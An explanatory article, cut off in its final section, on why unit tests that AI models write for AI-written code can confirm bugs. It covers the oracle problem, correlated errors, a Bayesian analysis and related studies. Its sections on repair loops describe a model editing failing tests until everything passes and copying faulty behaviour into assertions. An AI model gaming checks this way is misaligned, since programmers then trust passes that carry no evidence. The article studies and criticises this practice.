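# AI-generated tests that confirm bugs in AI-generated code

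## What a unit test checks and where its expected result comes from

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of another program, usually a single function, on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers keep these tests alongside the code and rerun them after each change to catch mistakes before customers encounter them. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier surveys which found that writing the tests can take more than 15% of development time. Large language models, the AI systems behind coding assistants, write them in seconds. Research on the practice has grown quickly, with the same review covering eight publications from 2023 and 75 from 2025.

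When a model writes tests for existing code, its input normally includes that code, which may contain a bug. If the model takes the expected results from what the code does, the test records the bug as correct behaviour and passes. This is harder to notice when the same assistant also wrote the code. The programmer then receives a program with passing tests, and may well treat them as evidence that the program works.

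### The parts of a test

Suppose a shop wants orders of 50 or more to ship free and smaller orders to pay a fee of 5. Someone writes this function:

```
def fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The condition should be `total >= 50`. As written, a customer who spends exactly 50 pays 5. The shop's rule is a specification, which states the intended behaviour separately from the code. The function's actual behaviour is what it does when it runs, and this differs from the specification only when the order total is exactly 50.

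A test for that value could be one line, `assert fee(50) == 0`. It has an input (50), a call (`fee(50)`) and an assertion, which states the expected result and fails if the code returns a different one. Tests of larger programs need more preparation, such as building objects or filling a stand-in database. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses "prefix" for all the statements that bring the code into the state under test, and "oracle" for the part that defines the expected result.

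### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides what the correct result is. Computers can generate any number of inputs and calls, but the expected result, such as the 0 in `fee(50) == 0`, needs a source, and for most programs nobody has a list of right answers. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. In the standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden's 1978 work and judge the problem much less well solved than generating test inputs. Where no specification or other automatic oracle is adequate, they write, the last resort is a person who knows roughly what the program is for.

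A single test doesn't need a full specification. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) reduces the requirement to knowing whether a given test should pass or fail on a given version of the code. Engineers may disagree even about that. For example, a shop manager who says "free shipping over 50" may or may not mean to include an order of exactly 50.

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, sorted 83 peer-reviewed studies of oracles that involve language models by what one would point to when defending the verdict. They distinguish seven sources. Applied to an order of exactly 50, the sources give different answers:

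| Source of the expected result | Expected fee for an order of 50 | Studies with this main source |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | 0, because the rule includes 50 | 35 |
| The current code, or tests that already exist for it | 5, because the code returns 5 | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | 0 or 5, depending on what the model learned about shops | 17 |
| Criteria that a person supplies | 0, if the person knows the rule | 7 |
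| A separate implementation | 0, if its programmer got the boundary right | 5 |
| An earlier version of the code | 5, if the bug is older than that version | 2 |
| Crashes or malformed output | None, since 5 is a well-formed fee | 0 |

The count of 17 understates how often the code itself influences the expected result. When Mughal and Bilal include each study's secondary source, 31 of the 83 studies use the current code or its existing tests. They also point out that identical assertions can get their expected results from different sources. A reader can't tell from `fee(50) == 5` whether its writer misread the rule, guessed, or ran the function and copied the output. Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far one can trust a test's verdict. This is a conceptual claim without measured error rates to support it, and they acknowledge that a defective specification can be a worse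 source than a well-checked reference implementation.

### Four assertions, two versions of the code

To see what an assertion is worth, one can run it twice, on the faulty function and on a version with the condition corrected to `>=`. In research the corrected version is the reference version, the one that investigators take as right and judge tests against. Four assertions about shipping fees give the four possible outcomes:

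| | Passes on the corrected code | Fails on the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty code** | `fee(80) == 0` is right, and the bug does not affect it | `fee(50) == 5` confirms the bug |
| **Fails on the faulty code** | `fee(50) == 0` reveals the bug | `fee(20) == 0` is wrong about both versions |

A bug-confirming test, such as `fee(50) == 5`, passes on the faulty code and fails on the reference version. Some researchers call such tests "fault-enforcing" or "bug-validating". A bug-revealing test does the reverse. The assertion `fee(20) == 0` fails on both versions because the assertion itself is wrong. Both versions correctly charge 5 on an order of 20, so the failure is a false alarm.

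Barr and colleagues treat an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects observed behaviour, and compare it with an imagined ground truth that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The assertion `fee(50) == 5` is unsound because it accepts a fee of 5, which is wrong, and incomplete because it rejects a fee of 0, which is right.

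In practice, a programmer has only the faulty function and no corrected version to run. The assertions `fee(50) == 5` and `fee(80) == 0` look the same because both pass. The two failing assertions also look the same, and someone has to check the shop's rule to find out that one reveals a real bug and the other is itself wrong.

### Coverage and mutants

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests run. The two passing assertions, `fee(50) == 5` and `fee(80) == 0`, both run the condition. The first then reaches `return 5` and the second `return 0`, so together they run every line and both branches. Coverage is 100%, but the function still overcharges the customer who spends 50. Coverage depends only on which code ran, so deleting both assertions and keeping the calls would leave it at 100%.

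A stricter measure uses mutants, which are copies of the code with a small, deliberate fault. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) gives the example of changing `size > 0` to `size > 1`. A test "kills" a mutant if its result differs between the mutant and the original, and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score. Unlike coverage, the mutation score rewards assertions that check something.

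Wrong assertions also raise the mutation score when the original code is faulty. Five mutants of the shipping function illustrate this: `>` becomes `>=`, `>` becomes `<`, 50 becomes 51, `return 0` becomes `return 1`, and `return 5` becomes `return 0`. The pair `fee(50) == 5` and `fee(80) == 0` kills all but the change to 51. Replacing the bug-confirming assertion with a correct one, `fee(20) == 5`, keeps coverage at 100% but lowers the score from four to three, because neither test now fails when `>` becomes `>=`. That mutant is the corrected program, so the first pair scored higher only because it rejected the fix. In line with this example, Chu and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues found coverage and mutation scores useful for comparing tests meant to guard existing behaviour, but unreliable when a generator worked from buggy code and the aim was to expose its defects.

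### When recording actual behaviour makes sense

Programmers have deliberately copied code's output into tests for decades. A regression test is meant to show when a later change alters existing behaviour, and for that purpose the old output is a reasonable standard. *Automatic Generation of Unit Regression Tests*, an early paper from MIT, describes running an input on the current version of the program, turning the returned values into assertions, and running the finished test on later versions to check that the results haven't changed.

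In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers explains how to write tests by hand for old code that nobody fully understands, taking the expected values from the code's own output. The programmer writes a test with a dummy expected value, runs it, and replaces the dummy with the actual value shown in the failure message. The finished test documents what the system does, whether or not that is correct. Feathers writes that when a system is in use, "in a way, it becomes its own specification". As a beginner, he fixed a bug and got complaints from users who had come to depend on it.

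The shipping function could be such a system. If it has run for ten years and a programmer now rewrites it to add express delivery, `fee(50) == 5` is a useful test even though it contradicts the shop's rule. The test fails if the rewrite changes that fee, and somebody should know about the change before it affects customers' bills, whichever amount is right.

Barr and colleagues note that regression testing implicitly assumes the previous version can serve as an oracle, or source of correct results, for existing functions. An article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's openly assumes that the application currently works as expected when it advises readers to "just blindly verify all the reported assertions".

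The output of new code can't be assumed to be correct, because no users rely on it and nobody has checked an earlier release. A test that copies its expected value from the function compares the function with itself, so it passes on the first run whatever the function does, provided the output is repeatable. If someone later corrects `>` to `>=` and the test fails, it reports the fix as a regression, and the programmer has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong.

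Some programmers guard against worthless tests by making sure they see each one fail. The ploeh blog's *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) recommends temporarily breaking existing code, watching the new test fail, and then restoring the code. This catches an assertion that can never fail, such as one that compares a value with itself, but it does not catch a wrong expected result. The test `fee(50) == 5` fails when someone changes `return 5` to `return 6` and passes again when the change is undone. Writing the test before the code would work better here, because the programmer has no output to copy and must take the expected fee from the rule. The ploeh blog's *AI-generated tests as ceremony* (2026) objects that having a model write tests for finished code skips the step of seeing a test fail, and that all tests passing is "hardly a useful criterion" for whether the tests are good.

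### Test generators before language models

Automatic test generators normally recorded the code's existing behaviour well before language models were used to write tests. *EvoSuite* (Fraser and Arcuri, 2011) introduced a tool for Java that searches for inputs that reach as much of the code as possible, then adds assertions that "concisely summarize the current behavior". The tool has no specification to work from, and it chooses assertions by how many mutants they expose. On the shipping function, this would favour an assertion at the boundary value of 50, with the wrong fee as its expected result.

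EvoSuite's developers intended these assertions as guidelines from which a tester can derive correct ones, and a person must change them where the code is faulty, according to *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015). In the paper's two experiments, a total of 97 participants tested Java classes into which the researchers had put faults, some writing tests by hand and others using EvoSuite. Coverage rose by up to 300% with the tool, but the number of faults that people found did not measurably improve.

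Randoop, another Java generator, writes regression tests and error-revealing tests to separate files. According to its manual (2024), the regression tests assert the code's current behaviour and all pass when Randoop generates them. In the manual's example, a test creates an empty set, checks whether it contains 100, and records the result "false". The error-revealing tests all fail, but they check general contracts that any object should obey, such as being equal to itself. A fee of 5 on an order of 50 does not break any of these contracts. Users can widen the check by specifying how their own methods should behave, but then a person is again supplying the expected behaviour.

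Language models seemed to offer a way around this, because they can use parts of a program that EvoSuite and Randoop ignore. Konstantinou and colleagues refer to the "natural channel" of code, meaning its names and other human wording, and to a model's exposure to large amounts of similar code. Someone who had never seen the shop's rule could infer it from a function named `free_from_50`, or from a comment above the function. Two tools built on this idea, TOGA and TOGLL, took their test prefixes from EvoSuite and used neural models to supply the expected results. TOGLL, the later tool, produced about 3.8 times as many correct assertions as TOGA, but about a quarter of TOGLL's assertions were false alarms.

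Comments and requirements can be poor sources of expected results. Barr and colleagues observe that programmers are more likely to write informal documentation than formal specifications, and that this documentation is often partial, ambiguous or inconsistent. A model also usually receives the code along with the description. Suppose the comment above `fee` describes free shipping for totals of 50 or more, but the line below it checks `total > 50`. The comment and the code then give different results for a total of exactly 50, and a test of that total can match only one of them.

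## Why a check loses value when it shares the code's errors

A programmer who runs generated tests usually learns only whether they passed. The more often those tests would pass even if the code were wrong, the less a pass should raise confidence in the code. A short formula gives the size of that increase in confidence and shows why the source of the tests matters.

### What a passing run is worth

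Let p be the chance that a piece of code is faulty before anyone tests it, m the chance that all its tests pass if it is faulty, and a the chance that they all pass if it is correct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the code is faulty once its tests have passed:

P(faulty | pass) = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·a)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions and 200 of them are faulty, so p = 0.2. Suppose also that the tests pass on 90% of the correct functions (a = 0.9) and fail on the rest because an assertion is wrong. Then 720 correct functions pass. The number of faulty functions that pass with them depends on m:

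| m | Faulty functions that pass | Chance of a fault after a pass | Chance of a fault after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 2.7% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 150 | 17.2% | 38% |
| 0.86 | 172 | 19.3% | 26% |
| 0.90 | 180 | 20.0% | 20% |

If the tests miss 10% of faulty functions (m = 0.10), a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 2.7%. If they miss 86% (m = 0.86), a pass lowers it only to 19.3%. Failures also become less informative at the higher miss rate. Out of 1,000 functions, 28 faulty ones and 80 correct ones fail the tests, so about three failures in four are false alarms.

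These numbers are illustrative, and the values of p and a are assumptions. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found detection rates of 25% for tests written without the faulty code and 14% for tests written after it. Subtracting these rates from one gives the values of 0.75 and 0.86 for m. This conversion is rough because the study counts a fault as detected only when there is a bug-revealing test. A set of tests whose only failing assertion fails on both the faulty code and the reference version therefore counts as a miss, although a programmer would see a failure. The study also excluded faults that more than half of the benchmark's own tests exposed, and easier faults would give a lower m.

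The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before testing, the odds of faulty to correct are 1 to 4, and a pass multiplies them by m/a. When m equals a, the odds don't change, so the pass carries no information. This happens when a tool rewrites every failing test until it passes. Both m and a reach 1, and all 1,000 functions pass, including the 200 that are faulty.

The ratio can exceed 1. If most of the tests were bug-confirming assertions such as `fee(50) == 5`, a pass would be evidence that the code is wrong.

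### How tests come to pass on faulty code

At least three things can raise m, and they need different remedies.

One way a test can share the code's errors is if the model copies the expected fee from the code it can see. Giving the model the shop's rule instead of the code prevents this, because the expected fee then has to come from the rule.

Hiding the code when asking for tests doesn't prevent the model from repeating a misreading of the instruction. Suppose the manager's instruction was "free shipping over 50", meaning to include 50, and the model took it to exclude 50 when it wrote the function. If the model is asked for tests in a new session and sees only the instruction, it may well misread it the same way again. The remedy is either a clearer instruction or a reader who makes different mistakes, such as a person or another model. Adding the example "an order of exactly 50 ships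 free" to the instruction would settle this case.

Filtering and repair can remove or alter correct tests. The assertion `fee(50) == 0` fails on the faulty function, so a generator that keeps only passing tests deletes it, and a repair loop may change the expected result from 0 to 5. Konstantinou and colleagues point out that most earlier generators assume the code is correct and so, by design, cannot reveal faults. In their own experiment, they let the repair loop fix only compilation errors, which left the expected results unchanged. The general remedy is to keep failing tests and have someone compare them with the specification.

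Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. A second model that sees the faulty code can copy from it just as the original model did. A loop that edits assertions until everything passes will overwrite a correct test, even one written from the specification alone. Shared misreading is the hardest of the three to remove by changing the workflow, and engineers studied it decades before language models wrote code.

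### Programs written apart that fail together

In the 1970s Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and a majority vote decides the output. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

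Supporters also thought they could avoid the oracle problem by running two versions of a program on many inputs and accepting the output whenever the versions agreed, so that no one had to work out the right answers. This approach relies on the assumption that two attempts rarely go wrong in the same way. A test depends on the same assumption when its expected result comes from a model's second attempt at the same problem.

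Earlier experiments had assumed that separately written programs fail independently, or had not been set up to test it. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested it directly. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the study. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

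Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results at the limited precision the task prescribed. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers tested for only one of the two. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and every input that broke the second program also broke the first. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to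 gaps in the programmers' geometry and numerical analysis. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had used and corrected. A shared teacher doesn't explain the pattern either, because all the common faults they analysed appeared at both universities.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. The original paper makes limited claims. The study covered one application, with short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines.

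Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had by then worked out why isolation might not be enough. They imagine the whole population of programmers who could have written a program, and define θ(x) as the share of them whose version would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen at random, who never communicate, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

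P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that two versions would fail together if their failures were independent, and the variance is how much the actual probability exceeds it. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. If some inputs are harder than others, versions will fail together more often than they would by chance, no matter how well the people who write them are kept apart.

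The shipping function shows how large the excess can be. Suppose 2% of orders come to exactly 50, half of all programmers get that boundary wrong, and nobody makes any other mistake. The average program then fails on 1% of orders. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of orders, but they both fail on 0.5%, fifty times as often. If someone used one of these programs to check another that had the fault, m would be 0.5. The boundary is a realistic hard input, since Knight and Leveson name the treatment of boundary conditions as a mistake that people working separately tend to make.

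### Do different language models make different mistakes?

The obvious response to a shared misreading is to have one model write the code and another write the tests. Several recent studies are relevant to how much this would help, although most of them measure programs or answers, not tests.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI instead of students. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent products running 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. That is nearly four times the expected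 number, compared with ten times in 1986, but the shared failures also occurred across products. Among pairs of failing programs from different agents, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from the same geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is larger than the smallest one that contains the points. Ron and colleagues also found that the specification, although people had debugged it before 1986, defined an angle ambiguously, which caused some programs to disagree with the reference in borderline cases.

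Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve mostly small or older models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they counted the tests that both programs in each pair failed and compared that count with the number expected by chance. Significantly more shared failures than expected by chance appeared in 65.9% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 71.8% on edge cases.

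In the same study, a majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so asking the same model again in different words is a weak check. Mixing models helped more, but no combination did better than the strongest single model.

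Counting failed tests may also make programs look more different than they are. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most had the same underlying mistake.

Outside programming, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse, that the strongest models' failures were the least similar to those of other models. Different measures may explain some of this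 disagreement. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas a strong programming model that avoids common mistakes will share fewer failed tests with weak ones. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, so it's unclear which pattern holds for them.

How similar two models' errors are is only part of what matters. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate it from how often each model errs. If two checkers have error rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

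P(both wrong) = e₁·e₂ + ρ·√(e₁(1 − e₁))·√(e₂(1 − e₂))

The formula holds for any pair of errors, including a misreading in the code and the same misreading in the tests. Suppose a model misreads the shipping rule in 20% of its functions and in 20% of its tests, and the tests always include an order of exactly 50. The correlation then determines both m and a:

| ρ | m | a | Runs that pass | Chance of a fault after a pass |
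|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 68% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 84% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% |

As the tests' errors become more like the code's, the tests pass more often, and each pass is weaker evidence that the code is correct. A team that judged an assistant by how often its tests pass would prefer the one in the bottom row.

Gorbett and colleagues measured both terms for 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which judged whether fixed statements were true. In readings of the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. The percentages don't carry over to unit tests because the models were judging short statements, but the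 formula still applies. It implies that a less accurate model from another company can be a worse checker than a more accurate one from the company whose model wrote the code.

### What assurance standards require

Organisations that build spacecraft and aircraft have formal rules on who may check software. NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent verification and validation for human spaceflight projects, projects costing over $1 billion, and certain others. It lists technical, managerial and financial independence as the key parameters. NASA funds and manages the work separately from the project under review, and its policy is to use only its own verification facility. The US National Academies describe independence as the verifying team being free to work without interference or restraint, and warn that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut verification when a project needs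 more of it.

Separate managers and budgets protect the verifier from people who want the software finished, but the verifier may still make the same mistakes as the developers. Knight and Leveson's students worked apart, at two universities, and their programs still shared faults. The risk is higher when an AI assistant checks its own code. A fresh session of the same model has no deadline, but it has the same training and is likely to misread the same sentence in the same way.

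Aviation rules deal more directly with the source of the expected result. The main standard, DO-178C, grades software from Level A, the most critical, to Level E. In Electronic Design's interview *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski says that for Level A his company measures coverage only with tests based on the low-level requirements, which describe the intended behaviour. This guards against copying the code's errors into the tests, because the expected results come from the requirements.

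Tests based on requirements are only as good as those requirements. In *Explicate '78*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out the reasoning behind DO-178C as an explicit argument. They found that it relies fundamentally on system requirements that come from outside the software process. If those requirements are bad, following the standard may produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. They add that DO-178C alone would serve poorly in fields where developers usually write their own requirements. An assistant that expands a one-line request into a detailed plan, then writes both the code and the tests from that plan, has much the same problem, because its tests can match the plan and still be wrong about what the user wanted.

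### The case for a partly dependent check

A check can be useful without being independent. Whenever m is below a, a pass lowers the chance of a fault, even if only slightly. At m = 0.86, tests that a model can write in seconds still catch 28 of the 200 faulty functions. Knight and Leveson similarly said their result showed that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

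Ron and colleagues have the best evidence that a check loses value when it shares the code's errors. They took a majority vote within every possible trio of their 48 programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. In each of the three programming languages, two or more programs also failed together on 419 inputs. This suggests that voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but left the shared ones.

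For the same reason, adding tests from the same source provides less evidence than adding the same number of tests with unrelated errors. With m = 0.75 and a = 0.9 again, passing nine sets of tests with unrelated errors would lower the chance that a function has a fault from 20% to 4.6%. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much independent information as two votes. If nine sets of tests likewise provided only as much information as two independent sets, the chance of a fault would be 14.8%.

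Whether a weak check does more good than harm also depends on what people do after code passes it. Suppose a human review would catch 30% of faults, or 60 of the 200, and the tests would catch 28. A team that runs the tests and keeps the review is better off than with the review alone. If it drops the review because the tests passed, it lets through 32 more faulty functions than it would have with the review alone.

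## Experiments that give the model faulty code to test

A test can pass on faulty code because its writer copied the code's behaviour, or because it never tries an input that triggers the fault. To see how much copying matters, researchers show a model a correct and a faulty version of the same program, ask for tests of each, and run all the tests on both versions. Everything else stays the same, so a consistent difference between the two sets of tests must come from the fault in the code the model saw.

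### The first measurement

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, made the first systematic comparison of this kind. They tested eleven models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, on 470 short Python tasks from three standard benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. Each task has a written description and a correct solution. To get realistic faulty versions, the researchers had the models attempt the tasks and picked one wrong attempt at random for each. Every model then wrote tests for that same attempt, which was usually another model's work. (A model's own faulty code could affect it differently.)

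The models wrote tests from five combinations of description and code. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks. A test counts as correct if it passes on the correct solution, and a faulty program counts as exposed if at least one correct test fails on it.

| What the model saw | Correct tests | Faulty programs exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 78.3% |
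| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 42.1% |

With a description present, replacing the correct code with faulty code lowered the share of correct tests from 73.9% to 47.1%. Models given faulty code did equally badly without the description. But the description made it more likely that at least one test was right about the fault, which raised the share of faulty programs exposed from 42.1% to 63.3%. Models that saw the description and no code did better still.

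These figures also give a rough upper limit for m, the chance that a faulty program passes all the tests. The limit is 0.37 with a description and 0.58 without one, because a program that fails a correct test can't pass them all. Both limits are well below the earlier figure of 0.86, which came from an experiment without easy faults, while Huang and colleagues used whatever mistakes the models made.

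Huang and colleagues also examined the incorrect tests that GPT-4 wrote for HumanEval. When the model had both the description and the faulty code, 98% of these tests had a wrong expected result. When it had only the faulty code, almost half had an unsuitable input instead, presumably because the code didn't show what the function was meant to accept. A smaller run with GPT-3.5 gave similar results in other languages. The share of tasks for which every test was correct fell from 81% to 71% in Java and from 34% to 23% in C++ when the code given with the description was faulty.

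The researchers found no strong correlation between a model's score at solving MBPP tasks and how much faulty code worsened its tests, so models that program better were not clearly harder to mislead. Eleven models are too few to rule out a weak correlation.

The paper also tests the models on 993 bugs from real Python projects. For most of these, the models wrote no correct tests from either version, mainly because the code was too long, so the comparison covers only the 41 bugs for which they did. Tests written from the correct code exposed 13.5% of these bugs, and tests written from the faulty code exposed 7.1%. The paper's headline result, that bug detection on real code is 47% worse, comes from this comparison.

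That result is weaker than it sounds. It counts a bug as found only if all the model's tests for that task are correct. If every correct test counts, the gap is much smaller, at 35.3% and 31.0%. Even under the stricter measure, five of the eleven models scored the same with either version. There were 41 bugs, so each one changes a model's score by 2.4 percentage points.

### Counting the tests that confirm the bug

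Huang and colleagues also measured how often the faulty code passed tests generated from the prompts without a description. It passed 34.8% of the tests written from faulty code and 26.3% of those written from correct code. They treated this pass rate as a measure of how much faulty code misguides a model.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, object that many tests pass on faulty code because they check for correct behavior, as `fee(80) == 0` does in the shipping example. Most of their own tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the fixed version.

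The 2024 figures still allow a fairer comparison. Subtracting the pass rate on faulty code from the share of correct tests cancels out the tests that pass on both versions, leaving the share of bug-revealing tests minus the share of bug-confirming ones. This difference is 62.3 − 26.3 = 36.0 percentage points for tests written from correct code without a description, and 47.0 − 34.8 = 12.2 points for tests written from faulty code.

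Copying the bug explains only some of the incorrect tests in these figures. Of every 100 tests written from faulty code, 53 failed on the correct solution. Only 35 of the 100 passed on the faulty code, so at most 35 of the 53 can have confirmed the bug. The other 18 or more failed on both versions.

Zhao and colleagues counted bug-confirming tests directly. They tested eleven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Grok-4, on 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs and their fixes in open-source projects. The models wrote significantly more bug-confirming tests and fewer bug-revealing ones when given the faulty code than when given the fixed code.

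One of their examples is a method that should compare two pieces of text by content, whatever kind of object holds them. The faulty version wrongly reports that the string "abc" differs from a text buffer that also contains "abc". A model that saw this version wrote a test asserting that the two are different.

The researchers also checked whether the models produced such tests only by chance. Using a standard score of how strongly a model favours one candidate text over another, they found that faulty code shifted the models' preference towards tests that assert the faulty behaviour. The effect persisted when the models revised their tests over several rounds of feedback.

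### Judging an assertion instead of writing one

In their study of model-generated oracles, Konstantinou and colleagues examined the expected result separately from the rest of the test. They gave models Java code from 24 open-source repositories, along with a finished test, and asked them to answer in one word whether the assertion was correct. An automatic tool made the faulty versions by changing small parts of the original code, and the wrong assertions were ones that had failed on the original.

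This gives four combinations of code and assertion, with up to 1,000 examples of each. The table shows how often each model gave the right verdict when given the whole class (the unit of Java code that contains the method) and its documentation. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, only on the correct assertions.

| Model | Correct assertion, correct code | Correct assertion, faulty code | Wrong assertion, correct code | Wrong assertion, faulty code |
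|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% | not tested | not tested |

The first two columns matter most because only the code differs between them. Every model accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. The drop was between 7 and 16 percentage points for the four older models and 27 for GPT-5-mini, which was much better than most of them on correct code. At least in this experiment, being more capable didn't make a model less likely to be misled by faulty code. A model that reads code more accurately may also detect more often that a correct assertion conflicts with the faulty code.

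The models' explanations support the same conclusion. One model rejected a correct assertion on the grounds that the method "is expected to return -2", a value that came from the faulty code.

Some of the absolute figures are also low because the models were partly judging whether an assertion was useful, as well as whether it was correct. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only 44% of correct assertions about correct code, although guessing would be right half the time. When Konstantinou and colleagues asked for reasons, the models' answers often described an assertion as true but too vague to be a useful check. This doesn't explain why the models rejected the same assertions more often when shown faulty code.

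The high figures in the last column don't show that models can recognise bug-confirming tests. The researchers didn't require the wrong assertions to match the faulty code, so many of those assertions probably contradict both the faulty and the correct versions. In the shipping example, `fee(20) == 0` is easy to reject, but `fee(50) == 5` is hard to reject when the code also returns 5. The experiment has no separate category for assertions of this second kind.

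The researchers tried two changes to the prompt in separate runs: telling GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy, and having it summarise the method before judging the assertion. Overall accuracy shifted only slightly, and the model still mostly based its verdicts on what the code did.

Test and variable names had a larger effect. In another experiment, the models judged assertions in tests written by developers, with names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` for a test and `path` for a variable. The researchers then replaced these names with `test0` and `var0`, in the style of EvoSuite, the older test generator. When the prompt included the whole class, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1% and DeepSeek V3's from 49.9% to 39.7%. Codestral, a model specialised in code, lost at most 6.6 percentage points in any version of the prompt.

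A test name like `shouldThrowForExistingPath` works as a small specification. TOGLL and similar tools start from EvoSuite's tests, whose names lack this information, so the model depends more on the code.

Konstantinou and colleagues also had the four older models write assertions, but only for correct code. When the models were given the whole class, between 62% and 77% of their single assertions compiled and passed, which was better than the same models did when judging assertions about correct code. When code is correct, copying its behaviour and understanding its purpose lead to the same result. The paper's conclusion that models tend to follow the implementation is therefore based on the judging experiments. Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence of how faulty code affects test writing.

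### When the model gets the right input or the bug report

Models can often write the right assertion even when shown faulty code, if someone else has chosen the input. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) took 36 recent bugs from open-source Java projects, each with a developer's test that exposes it. They removed the assertions from the tests and asked two older models, StarCoder and GPT-4o-mini, to write new ones. An attempt succeeded only if the completed test failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one.

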